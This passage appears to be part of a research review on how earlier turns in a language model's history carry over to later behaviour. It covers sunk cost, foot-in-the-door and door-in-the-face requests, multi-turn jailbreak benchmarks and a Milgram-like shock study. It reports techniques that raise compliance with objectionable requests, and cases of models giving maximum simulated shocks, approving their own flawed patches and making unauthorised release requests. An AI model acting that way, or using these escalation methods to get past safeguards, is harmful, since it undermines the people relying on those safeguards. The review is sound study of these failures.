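| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous reply |
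|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 14 | 6 | 13 |

Refusal appears to carry over most strongly when similar questions follow one another, but a model that handled each question separately would also tend to refuse several similar harmful questions in a row. Simhi and colleagues attribute the drop after shuffling to the loss of a coherent topic. Shuffling also separates similar questions, which could produce the same drop without any carry-over.

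Holding the question fixed removes this problem. Carry-over for refusal was then 17 and 5 points, more than the 3 points for hallucination but far below the 57 and 59 points in the main comparison. Using a single model could explain part of the gap. The fixed-question test also isn't a true history edit, because the experimenters didn't assign the previous reply. Conversations with an earlier refusal probably included a more alarming question before it, which could itself have made the model more cautious.

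Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, found that inserting a refusal into the history lowers later compliance, which is evidence that earlier behavior carries over to some extent. An agent that objected at step two of the permissions task might therefore be more likely to refuse at step five. Such runs would lower the mid-task rate of harm, and an experimenter who scripts only obedient histories would miss them.

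### What removing a turn can't separate

Deleting a turn removes its information, the pattern it set and any commitment it created. If the experimenter deletes the turn in which the agent gave the group access to the finished reports, the agent loses the fact that the group has access, an example of granting access, and the record that it took this step itself. A neutral summary can restore the facts, but separating the pattern from commitment requires showing the agent the same steps attributed to someone else.

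Pattern copying and commitment often predict the same behaviour. An agent that has granted access once may do so again because the record contains an example to follow, or because it took that step itself. So far the evidence favours copying, since random sentences can't commit an agent to a goal, and models also adopt drift from runs they didn't produce. However, the trading tasks repeat similar actions many times, which makes copying unusually easy, and none of these studies varied who the same steps were attributed to. A fairer test would use only earlier steps that look nothing like the harmful one, such as closing old accounts.

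An edited record may also no longer match the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that changing the history while keeping the environment fixed measures only the direct effect of what the agent sees. For example, if an experimenter deletes the merge from the record, the drive still contains the merged group. To measure the full effect of the merge, the experimenter would have to start the two runs before it happens, or change the record and the drive together.

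Rewriting the agent's turns can also make the user's messages no longer fit the conversation. "Thanks, now do the same for the next folder" makes little sense after four replies of "Acknowledged", and a real user would have objected well before step five.

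## Does it matter whose decision it was and what it cost?

Models can stick more firmly to an answer when it is their own, but it is much less clear that ownership also makes them persist with a course of action. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) let a model reconsider a first answer that it could see. It changed 13.1% of answers when they were its own and 33.2% when it was told that another model had given them. In a study of search agents, by contrast, crediting the earlier work to somebody else made no detectable difference to whether the agents abandoned a dead end. None of the experiments in this section measured whether a model took a harmful action, so they provide only indirect evidence about commitment pull.

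### Responsibility and cost in people

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (a 1974 working paper, published as a journal article in 1976), Staw studied why people stick with an earlier choice. Participants made business investment decisions. He varied whether they had made the first investment themselves or inherited it, and whether it turned out well or badly. According to *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, people were most likely to keep funding the original choice when they had made it themselves and it had gone badly, a pattern called escalation of commitment.

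The finding is well known, but replications have not clearly supported it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two, one from 2021 that failed and one from 2022 with mixed results.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports studies of the sunk-cost effect, which is a greater willingness to continue something because of such a cost. For example, two friends with tickets to a distant basketball game may be more willing to drive through a snowstorm if the tickets were expensive, although the money is gone whether they drive or not.

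A sunk-cost experiment can vary how much has been spent while the same person makes every decision. Staw's design instead varies who made the first decision, and somebody has spent the money either way. This makes it the closer model for commitment pull, which depends on who took the earlier steps. In the permissions task, a sunk-cost test might compare an agent that has completed four steps with one that has completed forty, but this also changes the length of the context and the facts in it. A responsibility test would keep the same four steps and change only who took them.

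### Changing the author but not the content

An attribution swap presents the same earlier actions but attributes them to the agent, the user or another model. It comes closest to isolating commitment because it preserves the facts, the length of the transcript and the visible pattern of actions, which deleting the agent's turns does not.

Experimenters can also change who the action is attributed to by telling the model who acted. This may not have the same effect as moving the action into the assistant's turn or having the model actually produce it.

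Who made the decision can still be relevant evidence, as with the senior administrator whose steps look like permission. A model may also have good reason to trust its own judgement over an unknown model's, which could produce a difference between the arms without any commitment pull.

### The model's own first answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. It answered correctly about three quarters of the time. A second prompt showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place, and let the model answer again. This prompt also stated the accuracy of a fictitious second model and gave that model's advice, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or offered no answer.

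Averaged over all kinds of advice, seeing its first answer cut the share of answers the model changed by 19.4 points, from 32.5% to 13.1%. Without advice, it never changed an answer it could see. In the attribution swap, the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Seeing the answer then made no significant difference, with change rates of 31.3% when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

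Kumaran and colleagues ran two further checks to test simpler explanations. The model might favour its visible answer because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in its weights, so they invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed only 17.2% of visible answers, compared with 33.2% of hidden ones. In the other check, the model had to say which of two numbers was even. The experimenters sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers and 8.8% of its own, so it wasn't just repeating whatever it saw. But this question has an obvious answer, and a model may copy more when it is unsure. The earlier swap is better evidence against copying, because the effect disappeared even though the visible answer was still there to copy.

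This result is weaker evidence that ownership matters for its own sake, because the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while Gemma had some basis for judging its own. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer can substitute for the evidence that produced it, and an answer from a source of unknown quality would be a poor substitute. Adding a condition where the other model was known to be as accurate as Gemma would help separate trust from a tendency to stay consistent.

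Attachment to an answer can also be weak. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones. When the second model disagreed, GPT-4o changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones, so seeing its own answer made little difference. Under disagreement, Gemma 3 12B changed 85.0% of hidden answers but only 39.2% of visible ones. If an agent's commitment works like GPT-4o's, an objection from a second model might be enough to overcome it.

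### Planted positions on moral dilemmas

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to judge on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a planted position that the model had not preferred, describing it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. A model counted as adopting the planted position if it now gave that position a higher probability than its original favourite.

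| Model | Labelled as the model's own | Labelled as the user's | Labelled as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The label mattered much less in the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer. The gap between the "own" and "another AI" labels was 5 points for GPT-5.4, and the largest gap was 27 points, for Qwen-3.7-Max. Results from GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how strongly a current agent would respond to being told that an earlier step was its own.

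Most of the effect depended on the word "your". The usual cue told the model to note its previous answer, so Wang and Koch tested the instruction to take note and the word "your" separately. GPT-4o adopted the planted position 80.6% of the time with both, 24.2% with "your" alone, 13.3% with the instruction alone and 10.8% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone raised adoption from 10.0% to 35.8%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini each adopted the position at about the same rate under all four wordings.

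The model did not reason its way to the planted position, so the experiment measures how much weight a model gives to a claim about its past. A model might also take the claim as a hint about the answer the user wants, but the GPT-4o results count against this. The "own" label had a larger effect than the "user" label, and a hint should work at least as well when the user openly holds the view.

Wang and Koch also tested how firmly models held a position they had adopted. They repeated the planted position, with the same author label, and added an argument for the model's original view. Seven of the eight models kept the planted position in 26% to 47% of cases. GPT-4o kept it in about 24% of cases under each of the three author labels, so the label seemed to affect whether the model adopted a position but not whether it kept it.

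This comparison has a selection problem, however. GPT-4o adopted 91% of the positions labelled as its own and only 17% of those labelled as another AI's. The smaller group probably contains the dilemmas on which GPT-4o was easiest to persuade, so authorship could affect persistence even though persistence was equal in the two groups.

### Judging an action after taking it

Khullar and colleagues come closer to an agent's situation because their models judged code patches and tool use. The models rated an action's risk or correctness on a ten-point scale. The action appeared either in the user's turn in a new context or in an earlier assistant turn. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch containing a security flaw when the structure of the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. The flaw came from misleading comments the researchers had inserted in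 the code.

Whether the model had really written the patch also mattered. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new context, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen working patch would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. Claude Sonnet 4, rating the same GPT-5 patches, stayed at 0.99 in both formats. GPT-5 was therefore lenient only when it had written the patch and also saw it as its own, so a scripted history would have missed the effect for this task.

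When Khullar and colleagues put a patch in the user's turn, average risk ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt said that the rater had written it, said that another model had, or didn't name an author. Kumaran and colleagues' effect, by contrast, disappeared once the prompt credited the answer to another model, but there the answer apparently stayed in the assistant's turn. Both results would make sense if a model is lenient only when the action is in its own turn and isn't attributed to anyone else. GPT-4o's strong response to the word "your" doesn't fit this account, though it may be a weakness of older models.

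Leniency isn't universal either. Ten models rated essays they had not written, and seven gave higher average harm ratings when the essay was attributed to them. Gemma 3 27B was the harshest, by 2.4 points. A model may distance itself from something it would not have written, which is another reason to be careful with scripted histories.

The arms of the computer-use test also differed in timing and consequences, as well as in whose action it was. In the baseline, the model assessed the risk of a possible action, while in the other arms it assessed an action it had supposedly taken, such as clicking a link in a scam email. Khullar and colleagues also excluded cases in which the model denied having taken the action or substituted a safer one, and those may well be the cases in which it was most cautious.

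All three studies measured judgements (a factual answer, a moral rating, or a rating or approval of an existing action), whereas commitment pull concerns the agent's next action. An agent in the permissions task might rate its merging of two staff groups too favourably and still refuse to give the merged group access to medical letters. It might also proceed with an action it had judged unsafe, as the *SEAM* agents often did.

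### Investments in a failing division

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* reran Staw's experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a company's financial executive and put $10 million into one of two divisions. Five years later in the story, it divided another $20 million between them. In the low-responsibility arm, a predecessor had made the first investment. Each arm had 500 runs in which the chosen division did badly and 500 in which it did well.

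After a bad result, the model gave the original division $4.65 million when it had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million when a predecessor had, a small difference in the opposite direction from escalation. After a good result, the amounts were $14.41 million and $14.19 million, with no significant difference. In a separate test, the model advised an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division and supported the plan in none of 500 runs.

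However, the arms differed in more than who made the decision. The responsible model was also told that senior management was watching its performance and that its job depended on good judgement, which could make it more careful with money. It chose its own division, while the experimenters drew the predecessor's at random, so the two arms may have contained different mixes of failing divisions.

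Escalation did appear in two other settings. When two copies of the model discussed the second investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one had the final say and the other only advised. All these runs combined responsibility with a bad result, so without a low-responsibility arm they can show that the form of discussion mattered but not that responsibility did. The published figures also conflict, because the average share going to one division is 46% in one group and 99% in the other but 49% overall, which is impossible for groups of nearly equal size.

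In the last setting, the model played a finance executive who had championed a now-declining division for more than twenty years. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and the executive was going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay and feared losing the job. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The executive stood to gain from propping up the division, so self-interest could explain the choice without any attachment to past decisions. A useful control would keep the stock options and money worries but have someone else champion the division.

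### A null result for sunk cost

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied the cost instead of the author. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B read about a business project and decided whether to continue it, with or without a sentence about what the company had already invested. Bose repeated this comparison in twelve conditions, which crossed three factors:

- whether the prompt named the psychological effect or presented the task as routine
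- whether the project came from the textbook version or was newly invented
- whether the model had no assigned personality, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one

The sentence made no difference in nine of the twelve conditions and changed the rate of continuing by less than 2 points in the other three. Bose's benchmark for people is about 35 points.

Naming the experiment in the prompt is a useful check because models have probably read about it. In a version of the Asch conformity test, where other participants all give the same wrong answer, gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt presented the textbook task as routine, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. The model can evidently act out a famous result when prompted, but naming sunk cost had no similar effect.

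However, every description also said that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Because the descriptions favored stopping so clearly, the experiment could have missed a modest pull. Suppose past spending doubles the odds of continuing. A model that would otherwise continue half the time would then continue 67% of the time, but a rate of 0.5% would rise only to about 1%. Each figure is based on 160 runs, so that smaller rise would amount to less than one extra run. The result is good evidence against a sunk-cost effect strong enough to override clear advice to stop, but weak evidence about close decisions.

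### Search agents on a dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured what agents did after unproductive work. Their agents answered questions by searching small collections of fictional documents. In one example, the agent had to find the organisation founded by the curator of an event. One chain of documents led from the event to the curator to the organisation, while another led through the organising committee to an unrelated company.

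Xiao and Yu compared three histories, the first of which was empty. The second contained ten scripted searches along the dead end, presented as the agent's own tool calls and results. The third had the same structure as the second and nearly the same length, but its ten searches led nowhere in particular. In each case, the agent then had twelve calls of its own. It counted as switching if at least one search in those calls returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

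If $p_0$, $p_N$ and $p_D$ are the shares of agents that switch after the empty, neutral and dead-end histories, the total drop in switching splits exactly into two parts:

$$p_0-p_D=(p_0-p_N)+(p_N-p_D).$$

The first bracket on the right is the effect of having any history of that length, which Xiao and Yu call generic load. The second is the effect of the dead end with load controlled. A separate comparison, $p_{\text{other}}-p_{\text{own}}$, measures the effect of provenance, meaning who did the earlier work. In it, the agent reads the same dead-end steps described as either its own work or a previous assistant's. A positive value means agents switched less after work described as their own. The table gives all the effects in percentage points.

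| Model | Total drop in switching | Generic load | Dead end, load controlled | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 0.0 | 17.4 | −3.0 |
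| Qwen3-Next | 76.5 | 13.0 | 63.5 | −8.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The dead end reduced switching in eight of the nine models, by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven of them and by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next. The neutral history also consisted of ten steps in the agent's own turns, but it reduced switching only in Qwen3-Next. For the other models, a record of their own work was therefore not enough to reduce switching, and the content of the record mattered.

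None of the provenance effects was statistically detectable. The largest, for Qwen3-Next, was in the opposite direction from what commitment would produce, since the agent switched less after somebody else's work. Taken at face value, the null result means the dead-end effect isn't commitment. The agents may have stayed on the dead end because the history contained names to search for and leads that looked unfinished, which would influence a newcomer just as much. Only the provenance comparison is designed to separate that influence from commitment pull, since $p_N-p_D$ includes both.

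But Xiao and Yu ran the provenance comparison in a different format. The dead-end effect came from a transcript of tool calls and results in the agent's own turns, while the provenance arms listed the steps as one-line text notes before the question. For Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the 95% interval for provenance was −1.9 to +1.9 points, the same interval published for comparisons in which every agent switched in both arms. So nearly all the agents probably switched after reading the notes, regardless of who was said to have written them. After the dead-end transcript, Opus 5 had switched in only 85% of runs. If the notes did not keep agents on the dead end, there was no persistence for ownership to explain.

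The null result therefore shows that calling the notes the agent's own doesn't create persistence. It doesn't show whether ownership contributed to the persistence seen with the transcript. This gap is important because Khullar and colleagues found that placing an action in the model's own turn mattered much more than stating who its author was.

The formats also differ in their final instruction. After the transcript, the user asked the agent to continue from where it had left off. If the transcript showed ten steps along a dead end, an obedient agent could take that as a request to keep following it. The notes ended with a plainer request to continue the investigation and answer the question.

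The switching measure also mixes persistence with giving up, because an agent that answered without searching again counted as not switching. A drop in switching might include agents that treated the ten earlier searches as enough work and stopped.

### Why the investment results disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from calling different manipulations by one name. Bose added a sentence about past spending and found no effect. In Xiao and Yu's study, where dead ends held agents back, the added material was ten searches and their results, which gave the agent something to copy and follow up. The rerun of Staw's task changed who had decided and found a reversed effect, while the scenario in which the championed division was given 69% added personal gain.

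The agents also had different information about their prospects. Bose's model read that abandoning the project was the better choice, and o4-mini saw the division's poor results. The search agents had to work out for themselves that their path was a dead end, and some may have continued because it still looked promising. A fair comparison would require telling half of the search agents that the path is a dead end. If the dead-end effect disappeared in that half, it came from agents misjudging their chances.

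In the main experiments, the agent never spent the money or did the work itself. In the vignettes, a company in a story had spent the money, and in the search study, a script had done the work. Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version in which the agents made their own searches, with the search tool steering the first five towards the dead end. Many agents answered before reaching an unsteered search. Among those that reached one, the share that switched ranged from 49% for Haiku 4.5 to 99% for MiniMax M2.5. Qwen3-Next switched in 24 of the 25 runs that reached an unsteered search, compared with only 23.5% of runs after the scripted dead end. Those 25 runs are a selected group out of 200, and no arm presented the same searches as another agent's work, so this version can't show whether work the agent has really done itself matters more. It does suggest that the very large effect in Qwen3-Next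 may depend on the scripted transcript.

Differences between models probably contribute too. Bose tested only gpt-oss-120B on sunk cost, and *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* tested only o4-mini. Xiao and Yu tested neither model, and the dead-end effects they found ranged from 0 to 63.5 points across models under a single design. But Bose cites another set of tests in which sunk-cost effects were weak or negligible in all eight models, so the choice of gpt-oss-120B is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

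The same concerns apply to an attribution swap with a harmful action. If the prompt in the permissions task includes an explicit rule that nobody outside personnel may read the medical letters, a model may refuse almost every time, regardless of who took the first four steps, and the test would miss a modest pull. The swap would be more sensitive with cases that the model refuses about half the time when it sees them without any earlier steps. The earlier steps should also stay in tool-call format in both arms, since that is the format in which a dead end held the search agents back. This may be difficult with some models. Xiao and Yu could not run the scripted histories on Claude Fable 5 because its safety layer blocked fabricated tool calls.

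## Does agreeing to a small request first raise compliance?

People who agree to a small request and carry it out can become more likely to agree to a larger one. In language models, the effect seems to depend on the first request. GPT-5 mini refused far fewer objectionable requests when its history contained a scripted reply in which it complied with an earlier one. But after it had answered a harmless factual question, it complied much less often with a sensitive question on the same topic.

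Sequential-request experiments make one request, then another, and measure the response to the second. They vary what the person or model has already agreed to, whereas the responsibility and sunk-cost experiments varied who made a decision or how much had already been invested in it.

### A phone survey and a home visit

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, named this effect the foot-in-the-door technique. A caller asked women a few questions about household soap, then a few days later asked to send a team of men to their homes for two hours to list their household products. Four groups differed in what happened before this larger request.

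| Group | Before the large request | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | agreed to answer the questions and answered them | 52.8% |
| Agree-only | agreed to answer, but the caller never asked the questions | 33.3% |
| Familiarisation | heard about the survey, with no request | 27.8% |
| One contact | no earlier call | 22.2% |

The one-contact group is the baseline. The familiarisation group tests whether knowing the caller is enough to raise agreement, and the agree-only group tests whether agreeing to the small request is enough without carrying it out.

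*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the performance group agreed significantly more often than the one-contact group, but not significantly more often than the agree-only group. The percentages are consistent with groups of 36 people, which would put the 95% interval for the difference between performing and only agreeing at roughly −3 to 42 percentage points. The experiment therefore can't establish whether carrying out the small request matters more than agreeing to it.

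An agent that has completed four steps of the permissions task is like a participant in the performance group. But no group in the experiment watched someone else answer the soap questions, so even a clear result would not isolate the effect of answering them oneself.

Dong and colleagues also used Llama-3-70B to simulate the participants. A basic version of their agent showed no significant differences between the groups. After they added components for emotion, imagined events and self-image, 55.6% of the agents in the performance group agreed, close to the human figure. But the researchers designed these components to imitate people, and the model's training data probably included descriptions of the experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when it isn't simulating a person.

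### Scripted compliance and harmless questions

The strongest evidence for a foot-in-the-door effect in models comes from Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), who tested seven principles of persuasion in 126,000 conversations. Jordan (2026) reports in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that the principles raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3% on average, and that commitment had the largest effect. In the commitment condition, the share of requests that GPT-5 mini didn't refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8%.

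The earlier compliance in that condition was scripted, so the model had not chosen it and may simply have copied the reply it saw. A foot-in-the-door history usually contains a milder form of the conduct being measured, so it partly shares the problem of the harmful histories in *History Anchors*.

Jordan's own experiment includes a harmless first request that the model really answers. Each of its 60 items ends with a question asking for the model's opinion on which of a group of real institutions is worst in some way, for example which advertising agency is most complacent about its problems. The question is the same in four conditions:

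- Cold: the model receives only this question.
- Warm-up: the model first answers a neutral question on the topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer.
- Related refusal: the model first receives a larger version of the request, which asks it to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagrees.
- Unrelated refusal: the model first receives the larger request from an item on a different topic.

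The model's reply to the first request stays in the conversation history. Nine models received every item ten times in each condition, and a reply counted as compliant only if two judge models both labeled it that way. The last column of the table comes from a separate run with its own cold condition.

| Model | Cold | After the warm-up | After the related refusal | Change from cold after an unrelated refusal (points) |
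|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −23.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −25.8 |
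| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −11.8 |

The warm-up tests whether any completed exchange makes a model more compliant. It lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. The drop was significant in seven. The other two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, complied so rarely in the cold condition that their rates could hardly drop. The models had written the earlier replies themselves, so a general tendency to keep complying after complying once should have raised compliance here.

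Compliance might still have dropped because models were trying to stay consistent with their earlier replies. When models refused these questions without a warm-up, they mostly objected that they lacked the evidence to judge. A model that had just given a factual answer may have held its next answer to the same standard and so become more cautious. The experiment can't confirm this, and Jordan notes that it lacks a condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic. The drop may also be specific to questions of this kind, because the warm-up made little difference on requests drawn from public refusal benchmarks.

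Whether compliance appears to rise also depends on whether the baseline is the warm-up or a cold request. Haiku 4.5 complied 13.8% of the time after the related refusal, which is 13.5 points more than after the warm-up but 16.0 points less than when asked cold. Likewise, an experiment that compared two mid-task arms could find a rise in harm even if a fresh agent would have done harm more often than the agents in either arm.

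An informal forum experiment also found almost no effect from harmless earlier answers. Eight models were told never to refuse and then asked about places that don't exist. They declined to invent an answer 53.7% of the time with no earlier questions and 54.3% after correctly answering three factual ones. With 637 answers in each condition, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −5 to 6 points even if all the answers are independent, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

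This experiment was a weak test of the foot-in-the-door technique, because answering real questions correctly isn't a smaller version of inventing facts. The topic of the earlier questions mattered more than whether any were asked. When all three were about real geography, the models declined to invent a place's details 72.2% of the time. Earlier medical questions seemed to have the opposite effect on questions about invented drugs, but the two scoring methods barely agreed on those answers.

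### After the model has refused

The related-refusal condition uses the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then asks for less. In the original experiment on people, which Jordan cites, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. If models simply stayed consistent with an earlier refusal, the technique should make them comply less often.

After a refusal in the history, compliance fell by 15.5 to 23.0 points in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose by 13.7 to 36.5 points in the other four Claude models. It didn't change significantly in GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. An earlier refusal doesn't reliably lead to another one, although inserted refusals did lower later compliance in the study by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

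Refusing an unrelated request first significantly lowered compliance in five models and raised it in Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, which helps explain the split. In all nine models, compliance was 0.7 to 22.8 points higher after a related refusal than after an unrelated one. Reducing the request therefore seems to raise compliance in general, while the effect of having just refused varies by model.

Some of the gain in Opus 5 isn't a response to a refusal. The model fully refused the larger request in only 57.5% of conversations, and in many of the others it had already provided much of the ranking. In those, answering the smaller question could mean little more than repeating part of an earlier answer, and the model complied at least 97% of the time, compared with 42.3% after a full refusal. In the refused cases alone, compliance still rose by 27 to 34 points, depending on how Jordan weights the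 runs.

The effect didn't appear for requests for something usable, such as instructions or code. On refused requests from public benchmarks, which were mostly of this kind, none of six models complied significantly more often after the related refusal. Opus 5's compliance fell by an estimated 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests and one run of each, the 95% interval was −33.3 to 6.7.

Compliance depended far more on what the request asked for than on what came before it. Jordan took 265 of the requests for usable content, which models had refused in some runs and answered in others, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests in every run. Experiments on opinions are a poor guide to whether an agent would give two hundred people access to medical letters, because doing so directly affects the world.

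### Invoking an earlier agreement

In an experiment from *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B coordinated work on a short brief about an event or a resource. It first agreed to prepare the brief with citations and to have the evidence reviewed. Another agent then asked for the brief to be released externally, which the user had not approved.

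In the first arm, the other agent ended its message by asking the coordinator to consider the proposal on its merits. In the second, it claimed that the earlier agreement supported the release. The coordinator made an unauthorised request in 26 of 60 runs in the first arm and 58 of 60 in the second. In 32 matched pairs, the coordinator made an unauthorised request only when the other agent cited the earlier agreement, and no pair showed the reverse.

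The coordinator had made the same agreement in both arms, so this comparison tests the effect of appealing to the agreement, not of the agreement itself. The appeal also replaced the sentence about judging the proposal on its merits, so part of the 53-point difference may come from removing a prompt to think, and part from a false claim that the coordinator took as permission. Boots acknowledges that the appeal may have changed the force of the request and suggests testing other wordings of equal length.

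Two further arms changed what came before the request.

| Arm | Unauthorised requests | Completed the required work |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Acknowledgement only | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Agreement | 26 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Agreement and appeal | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The coordinator made fewer unauthorised requests after the agreement than with no history, the reverse of a foot-in-the-door effect. The agreement included a promise to mark claims as verified only when evidence supported them, which may have made the coordinator more careful in general. But Boots cautions that the no-history arm differed in the whole preceding exchange, not only in the agreement. The low rate after a mere acknowledgement doesn't indicate caution, because the coordinator did none of the required work in those runs.

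All 60 pairs are variants of two tasks, and only one model was tested, so the result may not generalise much to other tasks or models. The counts are of attempts, because a separate permission check blocked every unauthorised release.

### Shocks that increase step by step

In *Boiling the Frog* and in the permissions task, an agent moves gradually from harmless steps to a harmful one. Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) studied a similar escalation with 11 open models in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*. In Stanley Milgram's original experiment, published in 1963, 65% of participants gave a stranger what they believed was the maximum electric shock when an experimenter told them to continue. In the new version, a model pressed buttons numbered 1 to 12 as a simulated learner made mistakes.

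In the published counts, models gave the final shock in 800 of 2,640 runs, or 30%. Three small models, Gemma 3n E4B, LFM2 24B and gpt-oss-20B, account for 615 of those 800 runs, while Kimi-K2.5 never reached the final button. The study's title therefore describes some of the models much better than others.

In all eight of the study's conditions, the shocks began at button 1. No model was asked to press button 12 straight away, so the results can't show whether the gradual increase raised compliance. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose hiding the model's past actions in a future experiment, which would help test the effect of that history.

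The conditions varied two features of that history. In half of them, the software removed the model's comments and kept only its choices to press or refuse. In half, it also inserted a scripted press, labeled as the assistant's, at every odd-numbered button. The table combines runs with and without a threat to shut the model down. The threat seemed to make less difference.

| Share of runs that reached the final shock | Model made every choice | Every other press scripted |
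|---|---|---|
| Comments kept | 19% | 31% |
| Comments removed | 33% | 39% |

The scripted presses may have made the models more likely to continue, but they also halved the number of chances to refuse. For example, a model with a 90% chance of pressing each button would reach the end in 28% of runs if it made all twelve choices itself, and in 53% if six were scripted. The higher rate with scripted presses could therefore occur even if the presses had no influence on the models.

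Commitment alone doesn't explain the effect of removing the comments, because the record of past choices was the same with or without them. A bare list of presses may be easier to copy. Removing the comments also removed any doubts the models had expressed, which might have helped them stop. An agent's own earlier words could therefore make a harmful step less likely.

A refusal didn't necessarily end a run. The simulated experimenter could insist up to five times, and a model that replied in the wrong format was asked again. For gpt-oss-120b, 33% to 62% of replies had the wrong format, depending on the condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy believe most of these were refusals, though they haven't checked. If so, some models meant to refuse but pressed the button when asked again.

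### More attempts, more successes

Studies with several turns also give the model repeated chances to comply. If each independent attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a direct request has a 10% chance of succeeding, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 41% of the time. An escalating conversation that gave a user five chances and succeeded in 41% of cases would therefore be no more effective than making the direct request in five separate conversations. Attempts within one conversation aren't independent, because the model's earlier refusals remain in its context and the user can respond to them.

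The number of attempts matters in jailbreak studies, where Jordan cites average success rates of 84% to 94% for foot-in-the-door attacks. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares five multi-turn attack methods on 159 harmful requests, separating the search budget (the number of attempts an attacker can make) from the content of the messages. Each method ran once with its original settings and up to 50 interactions, and again with at most 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts.

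Some methods did much worse with the smaller budget. The success rate of one that switches between strategies fell by 20 to 36 points across four target models, so much of its apparent strength came from the extra attempts. The foot-in-the-door method's success rate fell by at most 7.5 points.

The foot-in-the-door method's success rate depended heavily on how the study defined success. Against GPT-4o, the rate was 86.8% according to the method's own judge model, but 17.6% when all three judge models had to agree. Requiring agreement lowered the rate by 59 to 69 percentage points for every target model. Multi-turn attacks often produce partial answers, which a lenient judge may count as successes.

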